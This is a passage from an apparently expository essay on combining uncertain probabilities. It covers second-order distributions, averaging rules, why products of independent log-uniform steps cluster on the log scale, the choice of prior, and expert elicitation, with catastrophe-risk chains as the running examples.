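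The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or the use of expected payoffs to compare bets. Some decision theorists reject the use of expected payoffs and allow people to dislike the spread itself, a preference they call smooth ambiguity aversion. One can also easily doubt that exactly one candidate value is correct when the candidates are experts' opinions. But most of the replies accept the whole argument and point out how little it covers.

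### Why the split still matters

Suppose someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, and the overall risk that the ball is dangerous is 10%. There might be two equally likely urns with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or with risks of 1% and 19%. Or there might be a 90% chance of picking an urn with a risk of 0.1% and a 10% chance of picking one with a risk of 99.1%. In all three cases the risk on the first draw is 10%, so a single bet on it is worth the same.

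After the first draw, the cases separate. The table assumes that the person puts each ball back and keeps drawing from the same urn.

| Risks of the two urns | First ball dangerous | Second ball dangerous, if the first was safe | Second ball dangerous, if the first was dangerous | At least one dangerous ball in ten draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
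| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 9% | 18% | 49% |
| 0.1% (90% likely) or 99.1% (10% likely) | 10% | 0.2% | 98% | 11% |

The middle columns show how much a person learns from a single observation. With nearly identical urns, the first ball gives almost no information about the second. With urns at 0.1% and 99.1%, one ball is almost enough to identify the urn. Kyburg conceded that second-order probabilities reflect how willing someone is to change her probability when new evidence arrives.

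The collapse argument is still correct about every number in the table. The probability of at least one dangerous ball in ten draws is also an average over the urns, but the 10% alone is not enough to compute it. This matters for catastrophes when the risk recurs. A steady 2% a year gives a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be a steady 0% or a steady 4%, the chance is only 44%, although the risk in the coming year is 2% in both cases.

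A spread of probabilities can also make it worth investigating before acting. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of burning down this year. A builder explains that a bad electrician wired some houses in the area, and that those have a 50% chance of fire while the rest have a 1% chance. For the overall chance to be 10%, there must be about an 18% chance that he wired this house. A fire would cost $100,000, and new wiring would cost $10,000 and lower the risk to 1%. At a 10% risk, new wiring reduces the expected loss from fire by $9,000, so it isn't worth buying. If the bad electrician did wire the house, it reduces the expected loss by $49,000. An owner who finds out first can rewire only in that case, which saves her about $7,000 on average, before the cost of finding out.

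The split also matters for deciding where to intervene. Someone who could choose the urn would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9% in the first case, to 1% in the second and to 0.1% in the third, so choosing the urn is most valuable where the urns differ most. Someone who can't affect the choice of urn, and can only remove a few dangerous balls from it, may do more good where the urns differ less, because removing a few balls does little if nearly all of them are dangerous, and there is little left to remove if nearly all are safe. The same distribution could therefore be a reason to work on a problem or a reason not to, depending on whether the work affects the first stage or only the second.

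Expert surveys don't show whether the experts disagree about something people could change. Suppose three-quarters of the experts say that a step towards catastrophe is certain and a quarter say that it can't happen. They may disagree about something nobody can change soon, such as how people behave when they expect to die within the hour, or about what a government will decide, such as whether its submarine captains will need permission to fire. The answers would look the same in both cases, but in the second someone could try to change the outcome by lobbying the government.

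This is also why a second-order distribution means little until its author says what it is about. An ordinary coin can be described as having a 50% probability of heads in every possible world, or as certain to land heads in half of the worlds and certain to land tails in the other half. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, and the second has the widest spread possible for a distribution over probabilities with a mean of 50%.

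### Which average to use

Much of this debate took place in the comments on a survey-based estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, where people also argued about how to reduce a spread of probabilities to one number. The collapse argument leads to the arithmetic mean. The alternative is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a probability.

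One commenter proposed a test case. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. You win if both coins land heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%.

For the geometric mean of odds, convert 1% to odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and 49% to odds of 49 to 51, or 0.961. Multiply them and take the square root, which gives 0.0985. Converted back, that is 0.0985 ÷ 1.0985, or about 9%. (The commenter gave 9.85%, which is the figure for the odds before the last conversion.)

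Now suppose someone offers you $80 if you win and takes $20 if you lose, so you break even at a winning chance of 20%. You would expect to gain $5 per game if you used 25%, and to lose about $11 if you used 9%. In 1,000 games with a newly chosen coin B each time, you would win about 250 and come out about $5,000 ahead, so by using 9% you would have turned down a good bet.

The geometric mean also gives inconsistent probabilities here. For coin B alone, the odds of 2 to 98 and 98 to 2 cancel out and give a 50% chance of heads. Coin A's chance is also 50%, and the flips are independent, so by the chain rule both should land heads with probability 25%, but the geometric mean gave 9%. By symmetry, it also gives 9% to each of the other three outcomes (heads then tails, tails then heads, and two tails). The four probabilities should add up to 100%, since one of the outcomes must happen, but they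 add up to only 36%. Someone who took 9% as a fair price would sell a $100 ticket on each outcome for $9, collect $36, and always pay out $100.

The geometric mean of odds has a similar problem with the urns. It gives 10%, 4.6% and 0.3% for the three splits of the 10% risk, though the chance of drawing a dangerous ball on the first draw is 10% in all three.

Still, forecasting researchers have good reasons to like it for combining several forecasters' opinions. Its defenders cite two large comparisons of real forecasts in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also gives more weight to extreme answers. An arithmetic mean barely changes when one forecaster says 99.99% instead of 99%, although that answer implies a hundred times less chance of being wrong.

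The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and then both learn something that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. They update to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 25% before the news and 50% after it, and a single forecaster who started at 25% would also update to 50%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities goes from 30% to 50%, but a single forecaster who started at 30% would update to 56%. A group that uses arithmetic means can therefore get different answers depending on whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating.

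This discrepancy disappears for possible worlds. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The news was more likely in the 50% world, so it also raises that world's weight from 50% to 62.5%. Averaging 25% and 75% with the new weights gives 56%, the same result as updating the 30% average directly. The arithmetic mean falls short with the two forecasters only because nobody changed their weights.

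The two uses differ in whether exactly one candidate value must be correct. Coin B is one kind of coin or the other, so the arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability. Two forecasters who say 10% and 50% may both be wrong, or may each have noticed something the other missed. The rules of probability don't determine how to combine their answers, so a method's track record is a reasonable guide. One defender of the geometric mean made a similar distinction. He would use the geometric mean for forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence they have, and the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another.

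An analyst can use the geometric mean first and the arithmetic mean second. If three experts put the probability of a step at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of their odds is about 1%, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.7%. She might start from the 1%, put her own distribution around it to allow for error in the experts' estimates, and use the arithmetic mean of that distribution when she has to bet. Her final figure will normally be above 1%, because the high values in a lopsided distribution raise its mean more than the low values reduce it.

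The choice of average also matters in the four-step example, where the sampled products have an arithmetic mean of about 2.3% and the geometric mean of their odds is about 1%. If the products are candidate values of one unknown chance, the arithmetic mean is the probability to bet on. If the four distributions came from a survey of experts, each product may combine different experts' answers for different steps, and the result may be a number that none of them believes.

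## Why independent sampling gathers products in the middle

In the four-step example, 90% of the sampled products fell between about 0.11% and 9%, although the limits on the steps allow anything from 0.01% to 100%. The narrower range follows from the log-uniform distributions, the assumption of independence, and how sums of logarithms are distributed, so it can be calculated without a computer.

The median of each step's log-uniform distribution is 32%, so each draw is equally likely to be low (10% to 32%) or high (32% to 100%). Four independent draws have 16 equally likely patterns. Six have two low draws and two high ones, and eight have three of one kind and one of the other. Only one has four high draws, and even then the product is close to 100% only if all four are close to 100%. With eight steps, one pattern in 256 has every draw high.

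Most combinations of draws across the steps mix high and low values, so independent sampling gives most of the weight to products in the middle. Interval propagation does not account for how many combinations lead to each product.

### The square-root law

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

It's convenient to measure each step's range in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a range from 10% to 100% has a width of one. If each of n steps has a range of width w, the lowest and highest products are nw orders of magnitude apart, which is the width that interval propagation gives.

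To find how widely the sampled sums spread, note that the logarithm of a log-uniform quantity is uniform.

1. Averaging the squared distance from the midpoint over a uniform range of width w gives w²/12. This average is the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation.
2. If two draws are d₁ and d₂ away from their midpoints, the squared distance for their sum is d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂. With independent draws, a positive d₁ comes with a negative d₂ as often as with a positive one, so the last term averages to zero and the variances add.
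3. The variance of n steps is therefore nw²/12, and the standard deviation is w√(n/12).

The interval's width grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The standard deviation is 1/√(12n) of the interval's width, which is 29% for one step and 14% for four.

The table gives the exact results for steps between 10% and 100%. The fourth column is in orders of magnitude, and the last column gives the middle 90% as a share of the interval's width on the logarithmic scale.

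| Steps | Interval | Middle 90% of the sampled products | Standard deviation | Share of the interval's width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% to 100% | 11% to 89% | 0.29 | 90% |
| 2 | 1% to 100% | 2.1% to 48% | 0.41 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.01% to 100% | 0.11% to 9.0% | 0.58 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.000001% to 100% | 0.00045% to 0.22% | 0.82 | 34% |

As steps are added, the ratio of the sampled range's high end to its low end grows much more slowly than the interval's. It rises from 8 for one step to about 490 for eight, while the interval's ratio rises from 10 to 100 million. The top of the sampled range also drops from 89% to 0.22%, but the top of the interval stays at 100%.

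Independent sampling gathers products in the middle less strongly when one step is much more uncertain than the others, because the others can't cancel much of its error. Suppose the interval for a four-step chain covers eight orders of magnitude and each step is sampled log-uniformly. If each step contributes two orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of the product is 1.15 orders of magnitude. If one step contributes five and the others one each, it is 1.53.

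Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) ran into an extreme case of this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, when they estimated the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven uncertain factors. They noted that products of independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution as the number of factors grows, but their result had two humps because there were only seven factors and one of them had a two-humped distribution.

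### The four-step example worked out

Each step with a probability between 10% and 100% lowers the product by between zero and one order of magnitude. If the four steps together lower it by s orders of magnitude, the product is 10⁻ˢ. For example, if s is 2, the product is 1%.

The chance that four independent uniform amounts add up to s or less is

- s⁴/24, if s is between 0 and 1
- (s⁴ − 4(s − 1)⁴)/24, if s is between 1 and 2

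The first formula gives the volume of a corner of a four-dimensional cube, just as s²/2 gives the area of a triangle in the corner of a square. The second subtracts the parts of that corner that extend outside the cube, where a single step would reduce the product by more than one order of magnitude. For s above 2, we can use the symmetry of the distribution around 2.

1. By symmetry, half of the sums are below 2, so the median product is 1%.
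2. For the top of the middle 90%, we need the value of s with a 5% chance of a smaller sum. At s = 1 the chance is 1/24, or 4.2%, so the value must be slightly above 1. Setting the second formula equal to 5% gives s = 1.047, and the product is 10^−1.047, or about 9.0%.
3. By symmetry, the bottom is at s = 4 − 1.047 = 2.953, which gives about 0.11%.
4. The mean is 39% to the fourth power, or about 2.3%, as before. The 39% is (100% − 10%) divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or 0.9/2.303.

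The first formula also gives the chance of a very high product. A product above 50% requires s to be below 0.301, which has a probability of 0.301⁴/24, or about 1 in 2,900. The compounding that Bogen described is severe here too. The 95th percentile of each step is 89%, and multiplying four of these gives 63%, but only about 1 in 15,000 sampled products exceeds 63%.

A common shortcut is to treat the sum of the logarithms as a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Here that gives 0.11% to 8.9% for the middle 90% of products, which is almost exactly right. But it puts the chance of a product above 50% at about 1 in 600, nearly five times too high, and assigns some probability to products above 100%. Young (2009), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes on how moving fluids stretch and mix what they carry, warns that the bell curve describes the logarithm of a product well only near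 the centre. An analyst interested in the highest products should use the exact formula or sampling.

### The middle of which scale

The middle of the interval from 0.01% to 100% is 1% on a logarithmic scale but about 50% on an ordinary one. The sampled products gather around the first of these:

| Product | Share of the sampled products | Share of the ordinary scale | Share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
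| 0.01% to 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 46% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% to 10% | 46% | 9% | 60% |
| 10% to 100% | 4% | 90% | 31% |

On the logarithmic scale, 92% of the products lie in the middle half of the interval. On the ordinary scale, about 96% of them lie in the bottom tenth, and only about 1 in 180 is between 25% and 75%. Koolen makes this point in the title of *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale*.

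The products cluster towards zero because a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. If one draw is 10%, the product is at most 10%, even if the other three draws are all 100%. A draw of 100%, by contrast, leaves the product of the other three unchanged. In half of all samples, the smallest of the four draws is below about 14%, so the product is too. The product can exceed 50% only if all four draws do, and each has only a 30% chance of that.

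Low and high draws balance on a logarithmic scale. Compared with a draw at the median of 32%, a draw of 10% divides the product by 3.2 and a draw of 100% multiplies it by 3.2. But if the product starts at 1%, these changes take it to 0.3% and 3.2%, both close to zero on the ordinary scale.

In Ferson's mailing-list problem, the hump was near the middle of the ordinary scale because the ranges were narrow. The upper limit of A was only twice its lower limit, and B's range was narrower still. The ordinary and logarithmic scales hardly differ over such narrow ranges, but they differ a great deal when each step is uncertain by a factor of ten.

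### The mean of the products

The 2.3% relies on the rule that, under independence, the mean of the products equals the product of the step means. To prove it for two steps, suppose the first step probability takes the values a₁, a₂ and so on with weights u₁, u₂ and so on, and the second takes the values b₁, b₂ and so on with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Independence means that the pair aᵢ and bⱼ has the weight uᵢvⱼ. The mean of the product is then

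Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢvⱼaᵢbⱼ = (Σᵢ uᵢaᵢ) × (Σⱼ vⱼbⱼ)

and the right-hand side is the first mean times the second. For a third step, treat the product of the first two as a single quantity, which is independent of the third, and apply the same argument again. For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums.

For example, suppose each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 100%, so each has a mean of 55%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 10%, 10% and 100%. Their mean is 30.25%, which is 55% × 55%.

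The identity holds for independent distributions of any shape. (If high values of one step tend to come with high values of the others, the mean of the products is higher.) Sampling therefore does not change the probability to use for a single bet on the catastrophe, as the collapse argument implied. The analyst would be wrong to bet on less than 2.3% after seeing that most of the products are small, since the mean already includes them.

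Only about 27% of the products are above the mean. The 4% of products that exceed 10% contribute almost a third of the mean, as the last column of the table shows, so the mean is 2.3 times the median. This ratio grows by a factor of about 1.24 with each step, and with 20 steps the mean would be about 70 times the median.

This gap between a typical product and the average one is easier to see with money. Young gives the example of a stock that doubles in a year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. Its value grows by a factor of 17/16 a year on average, so after 30 years its expected value is about 6.2 times what an investor put in. But her chance of doing that well is less than 1 in 39, and her chance of at least breaking even is about 1 in 9. In a game Koolen describes, a player starts with a dollar and has an expected payoff of 3 million dollars, but her chance of ending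 with at least that dollar is about 1 in 27,000.

Bates concludes in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" for chains of very uncertain probabilities. The mean does mislead someone who takes it for a typical value, but not someone placing a bet.

As with repeated draws from one urn, the spread does matter when many cases share the same unknown probability. Sandberg and colleagues imagined a galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance of intelligent life arising at any one star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its mean of 0.1, the chance is 1 in a billion per star. The galaxy would then have 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the chance of it being empty would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

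Sampling the nine factors instead left the galaxy empty about 21% of the time. By the mean identity, the expected number of inhabited stars is still 100. But a high draw can at most double a factor from 0.1 to 0.2, while a draw of 0.001 cuts it to a hundredth, so most products are well below 1 in a billion. The median product corresponds to only about 9 inhabited stars, and some products are so low that an empty galaxy is likely. In this example, sampling is needed to find the chance of an empty galaxy but not the expected number of inhabited stars.

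### Why more samples don't help

A Monte Carlo estimate of the mean is slightly off because the computer draws only a limited number of products. In the four-step example, 10,000 draws give a mean of 2.33% with a typical error of about 0.04 percentage points. A million draws reduce the error to 0.004 points, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

With more draws, the ends of the range that holds the middle 90% of the products settle at 0.11% and 9.0%. The number of steps and the assumed distributions determine how far apart the ends are, and drawing more products only locates them more precisely.

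Longer chains need more draws for an accurate mean, because the mean depends on high products that rarely turn up. In the simulation exercises in *Random multiplicative processes*, the observed average fluctuates greatly until there are enough trials to include these rare products in their proper proportion. For a chain of 20 steps, each between 10% and 100%, 10,000 draws would typically miss the mean by about 30%. If the uncertainties are independent, an analyst can avoid this error by multiplying the step means.

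Gray, De Angelis and Ferson (2021), in *Towards Puffin*, used a sum of five unknown quantities, each between 0 and 1, to show a problem that simulation can't fix. Something bad happens if the sum reaches 4.5. They gave every quantity a uniform distribution and drew the five independently a million times. The sum reached 4.5 in 2.53 of every 10,000 draws.

The same formula as for the four-step example, with five quantities instead of four, gives 0.5⁵/120, or 2.60 in 10,000. The difference is about what one would expect from chance in a million draws. (On a logarithmic scale this is also a chain of five steps between 10% and 100%, and 2.60 in 10,000 is the chance that their product is at least 32%.)

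A billion draws would bring the simulated frequency closer to 2.60 in 10,000, but all anyone knew about the five quantities was that each was between 0 and 1. Gray and colleagues point out that all five may be much more likely to be near 1 than near 0, or that a high value of one may tend to come with high values of the others. In either case, the bad outcome could be far more common than 2.60 in 10,000. Ferson made the same complaint in 1996, writing that the true risk may be well above the simulated one "even with infinitely many replications".

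## The choice of distribution for each step

Gray and colleagues used uniform distributions for their five quantities, while the analyst in the four-step example used log-uniform ones. Both choices are meant to add no information beyond the limits, but they lead to different answers.

### Turning limits into a distribution

The principle of insufficient reason is older than Laplace. In *Indifference*, the philosopher van Fraassen traces it to a note Leibniz wrote in 1678. He finds a second rule in it besides equal weight, which is to treat different quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. Someone who draws values for four steps independently from uniform distributions follows both rules.

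In the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli multiplied probabilities to test whether chance could explain why the six known planets all orbit within 7.5° of the plane of the sun's equator. The largest possible tilt is 90°, so he gave each planet a 7.5 ÷ 90, or 1 in 12, chance of orbiting that close to it, and multiplied six of these to get about 3 in 10 million. Buffon instead compared the orbits with each other, took 180° as the largest tilt, and got about 1 in 10 million. Neither had evidence about how chance would arrange planets.

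Maximum entropy is a more general version of the idea, which Ferson traces to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The entropy of a distribution measures how evenly it spreads its weight over the possible cases. For weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

H = −(w₁ log₂ w₁ + w₂ log₂ w₂ + …)

The maximum entropy rule is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. For example, four cases with 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of about 1.36 bits. If we know only the limits, the rule gives the uniform distribution. If we also know the mean, it gives a curve that leans towards one end, so the rule can use information that Laplace's principle cannot.

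The maximum-entropy distribution depends on how someone divides the range into cases. If she divides 10% to 100% into nine cases of ten percentage points each, the case from 10% to 20% gets a weight of 11%. If she instead makes the ratio of upper to lower end the same for every case, the stretch from 10% to 20% gets about 30%. Each distribution has the highest possible entropy for its own list of cases, so maximizing entropy doesn't determine which list to use.

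### Equal weight on which quantity?

Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm depends on which quantity is weighted equally. Giving equal weight to all possible lengths makes it 1/2. An edge shorter than 1 cm is the same as a face smaller than 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so giving equal weight to all possible areas makes it 1/4. Doing the same with volume makes it 1/8.

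John Maynard Keynes thought he could safely apply the principle of indifference to intervals of equal length. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, objected that this still allows two answers for a substance whose density is between 1 and 3. If equal intervals of density are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the density is below 2. Specific volume is 1 divided by density, so it is between 1/3 and 1. If equal intervals of specific volume are equally likely instead, the chance is 75%.

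Jaynes replied to puzzles like these by asking which changes leave a problem the same. The cubes are the same whether we measure them in centimetres or inches, so the answer shouldn't change if we multiply every length by a constant. Only the log-uniform distribution has this property. It can't cover a range that starts at zero, which contains infinitely many orders of magnitude, but it works for cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm. The probability that the edge is below 2 cm is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, and so is the probability that the area is below 4 cm². The log-uniform distribution also gives one answer to Ramsey's density problem instead of two.

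Symmetry can even lead to correct predictions. Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor will cross one of a set of parallel lines that are two needle lengths apart. Giving equal weight to every angle of the needle yields 1/π, or about 32%, and people who dropped needles got results very close to that. Giving equal weight to every distance the needle could extend at right angles to the lines yields 25%. We can reject this second weighting because its answer changes if we turn the floor, which should not affect how the needle lands.

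To use Jaynes's method on a step probability, we would need a change that leaves the problem the same. Changing units doesn't work, because probabilities have no units. Doubling every length in the factory gives another possible set of cubes, but doubling a probability of 60% gives 120%. The best argument for the log-uniform distribution therefore doesn't apply to the step probabilities in a catastrophe chain.

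Van Fraassen's last example is a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform distribution for water's share of the mixture gives a 27% chance that at least half of it is water, while a log-uniform distribution for the ratio of wine to water gives a 50% chance. As with the cubes, the units are irrelevant, but the two answers still disagree.

A step whose probability is between 10% and 90% poses the same problem. The water's share corresponds to the step's probability, the wine's share to the probability that the step fails, and the ratio of water to wine to the odds. The 27% is therefore the chance that the step is more likely than not. An analyst can be equally ignorant about all three quantities, and the table shows the results of spreading her weight evenly over each.

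| What gets equal weight | Chance that the step is more likely than not | Mean of one step | Mean of four independent steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of the probability that the step happens | 27% | 36% | 1.8% |
| The probability itself | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Logarithm of the odds | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Logarithm of the probability that the step fails | 73% | 64% | 16% |

The first and last rows differ only in whether she asked "how likely is it that leaders escalate?" or "how likely is it that they hold back?", but the chain's mean is nine times as high in the last row. Using the odds or the plain probability at least avoids this problem, because the distribution is the same whichever question she asks.

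Jaynes himself accepted that the wine and water problem remains ambiguous. He wrote that if we specify only "complete ignorance", we can't expect any definite distribution to follow, because the phrase is too vague to define a mathematical problem. Van Fraassen goes further and thinks that when a symmetry argument predicts something correctly, we were lucky that nature fit the model we started with.

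### What the choice costs in the four-step example

With limits of 10% and 100%, a uniform distribution for each step has a mean of 55%, and a log-uniform one has a mean of 39%. Multiplying the means of four such steps raises the ratio between the two results from about 1.4 to about 3.9.

| Distribution of each step | Mean of the products | Median | Middle 90% | Share of products above 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
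| Uniform | 9.2% | about 5.5% | about 0.6% to 31% | about 30% |
| Log-uniform | 2.3% | 1% | 0.11% to 9.0% | 4% |

If each step has a uniform distribution, the probability to bet on is four times as high, and the chance of a product above 10% rises from 1 in 24 to almost 1 in 3, even though the limits and the independence assumption are the same.

With eight steps, the uniform distribution gives a mean of 0.84% and the log-uniform distribution gives 0.05%. The ratio between the two means grows by a factor of 1.4 with each step.

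The choice of distribution matters less when the limits are narrower. Hellman's range for the probability of a Cuban crisis turning nuclear was 10% to 50%, which has a mean of 30% if uniform and 25% if log-uniform. The product of four such steps would have a mean of 0.8% or 0.4%, respectively. The choice matters most when the analyst knows least and so has the least basis for making it.

### Lowering the floor lowers the risk

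The lower limit, or floor, of a log-uniform distribution has a strong effect on its mean. If the floor is a and the upper limit is 100%, the mean is

(1 − a) ÷ ln(1/a)

which is 39% for a floor of 10%, 21% for 1%, and 14% for 0.1%. Each time the floor drops by a factor of ten, the new order of magnitude takes an equal share of the weight from the ones above it. With a floor of 0.1%, values between 10% and 100% have only a third of the weight, and the values below them add little to the mean.

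Two analysts might estimate the same four-step chain. One has studied each step and can rule out probabilities below 10%, while the other knows less and can rule out only those below 0.1%. The second analyst's mean for the chain is 0.044%, about 50 times lower than the first's 2.3%. A planner who spends in proportion to the probability would therefore spend less on the catastrophe if he hired the less informed analyst.

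Interval propagation doesn't have this problem. The second analyst's interval has a much lower bottom, but its top is still 100%.

The second analyst should lower her estimate if she knows of a safeguard that might make a step very unlikely. But analysts often lower the floor only because they can't think of a reason to exclude small values. On a logarithmic scale, this caution can only push a step's mean down, because the scale has unlimited room below 10% and none above 100%.

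The floor has little effect on the mean of a uniform distribution, which falls only from 55% to 50% as the floor goes from 10% to 0.1%. Uniform distributions have the opposite weakness of giving nearly all their weight to high values. An analyst who says that a step's probability may be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, and represents this with a uniform distribution, assumes a 90% chance that the probability is above 10%.

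### Splitting a step

The number of steps in a chain depends on how finely the analyst describes the path to the catastrophe. Hellman used one step for a crisis crossing the nuclear threshold. Another analyst might use two, one for an attack on a submarine carrying nuclear torpedoes and another for its captain firing one of them.

Suppose the single step has a probability between 1% and 100%. A log-uniform distribution over that range has a mean of 21%. If the step is split into two, each between 10% and 100%, interval propagation still gives 1% to 100% for the two together. But if the two steps are independent and log-uniform, their combined mean is 39% × 39%, or 15%. The split lowers the mean probability by more than a quarter without any new information about submarines.

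The four-step example has an interval of 0.01% to 100%, and other numbers of steps could produce the same interval:

| Number of steps | Limits of each step | Mean with log-uniform steps | Mean with uniform steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% to 100% | 10.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% to 100% | 4.6% | 26% |
| 4 | 10% to 100% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 32% to 100% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

With more and more steps, both columns approach 1%, the midpoint of the interval on the logarithmic scale, because of the square-root law.

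An analyst could avoid the drop by choosing distributions for the two halves that reproduce her original distribution for the whole. If that was log-uniform between 1% and 100%, one half could be log-uniform between 10% and 100% and the other either 10% or 100% with equal probability. The mean is then 39% × 55% = 21%, as before. But nobody would choose this pair by default. If the log-uniform distribution represented ignorance about any step, it would have to apply to the whole step and to both halves, which is impossible if the halves are independent.

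### Two priors for the same ignorance

Astronomers have the same problem with the probability that intelligent life arises on a given planet. Two physicists' priors for it, meaning the distributions they held before seeing the evidence, lead to very different conclusions about whether we are alone.

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, describes an argument from a 2014 book by Max Tegmark. We don't know the probability that intelligent life arises on a given planet even to within an order of magnitude, so Tegmark gives equal weight to each order of magnitude. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ rocky planets, so we probably have company if the probability is above 10⁻²¹. But it could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or far smaller. The 21 orders of magnitude above 10⁻²¹ are a small part of the range, so Tegmark concludes that we are probably alone.

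Lacki objects that the argument sets no lower bound on the probability, and that any bound we choose determines the answer. The observable universe has a finite number of possible configurations, which suggests a bound of around 10 to the power −10¹²². He estimates the prior probability that we are not alone would then be about 10⁻¹²², and no evidence could ever convince someone who starts there. If she saw an alien, she could never be sure that the chance she was hallucinating was below 1 in 10¹²².

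His alternative starts from a reason for the ignorance. Suppose that intelligence needs N independent conditions, each with a probability of 1/2, so the probability of getting all of them is 2⁻ᴺ. One condition gives 1/2, ten give about 1 in 1,000, and 100 give about 10⁻³⁰. People disagree about whether N is a handful or in the thousands, so Lacki puts equal weight on each order of magnitude of N. This is roughly equal weight on the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability, and he calls it the log log prior. (The exact version gives equal weight to ln(1 − ln P), because without the added 1 a probability close to 100% would get infinite weight.)

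Lacki bases his own floor on the number of possible genome sequences and gets an 18% probability that other intelligent life exists in the observable universe. Other assumptions about the floor, and about how many chances a planet has to produce intelligence, give probabilities between 1.4% and 47%. The next table shows roughly how much weight each prior puts on probabilities above 10⁻²¹.

| Floor | Tegmark's log-uniform prior | Lacki's log log prior |
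| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21% | 72% |
| 10 to the power −1,000 | 2.1% | 50% |
| 10 to the power −1 billion | 0.000002% | 18% |
| 10 to the power −10¹²² | about 10⁻¹²¹ | 1.4% |

The log log prior still depends on the floor, but much less. Lacki also admits that the base of the logarithm affects the answer a little, and that base 4 (the number of letters in the genetic code) or base 20 (the number of amino acids used in proteins) might suit some versions of the problem better than the base he used.

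His N conditions are a chain whose number of steps nobody knows, so we can try his prior on the four-step example as well. It gives each step a mean of 48%, between the log-uniform and uniform results. Here are the means for the whole chain:

| Floor of each step | Uniform | Log log | Log-uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 1.4% | 0.21% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.69% | 0.044% |

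Lacki's prior is easier to argue about than a default because it depends on a claim about why the probability is uncertain. His reasoning has some appeal if we have no idea how many things must go right for life to appear. It has less appeal for a national leader's decision in a crisis, because nobody suspects that such a decision might depend on billions of conditions.

### Elicitation as a defence

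A subjective Bayesian, who takes every probability to be somebody's degree of belief, can accept all of this and still sample from a distribution for each step. In her view, that distribution should express what the analyst or an expert believes about the step, rather than be derived from ignorance.

Elicitation is the process of getting a distribution from a person. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues say in *Uncertain Judgements* that it matters most where expert knowledge is essentially the only good source of information, such as in assessing the safety of nuclear installations or the risk of terrorist attacks. The same is true of many catastrophe chains.

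O'Hagan and Oakley (2004), responding to the problems from the Sandia workshop, argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. If O'Hagan was right that nobody knows only the limits of a quantity, a person who says the probability of the third step is "between 10% and 100%" could say more. She would probably have an opinion if asked whether 15% or 90% was more plausible.

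This defence answers the paradoxes. If the analyst thinks a step's probability is as likely to lie between 10% and 20% as between 50% and 100%, then the log-uniform distribution describes her belief, and it doesn't matter that someone with other beliefs would spread the weight differently. The less informed analyst with the lower floor has a lower estimate because she takes tiny probabilities seriously. Splitting a step doesn't change anything either, because the distributions an analyst chooses for the two halves would have to agree with her belief about the whole step.

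But the defence works only if she has a precise enough belief. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that an expert usually makes only a few statements, such as a median and some other percentiles, and that these don't determine a unique distribution. The usual remedy is to fit a convenient type of curve. They object that this forces the expert's beliefs to fit the curve and ignores all the other distributions that agree with what the expert said.

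To see how much this matters in the four-step example, suppose an expert gives limits of 10% and 100% and a median of 32% for every step, and keep the assumption of independence.

1. The lowest mean that fits her answers comes from putting half of the weight at 10% and half at 32%, which gives 21%.
2. The highest comes from putting half at 32% and half at 100%, which gives 66%.
3. The mean for the chain is therefore anywhere between 0.19% and 19%.

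If she also gives quartiles of 18% and 56%, the chain's mean is between 0.7% and 7%. To narrow that range to a factor of two, she would have to give about 13 percentiles for each step, or 52 judgments in all.

These bounds are wider than necessary because they allow distributions with all their weight on a few points, which nobody believes. An expert who agrees that her distribution is smooth rules out most of this range. O'Hagan and Oakley also used a method that quantifies the imprecision in experts' statements, rather than treating a few answers as if they gave an exact curve.

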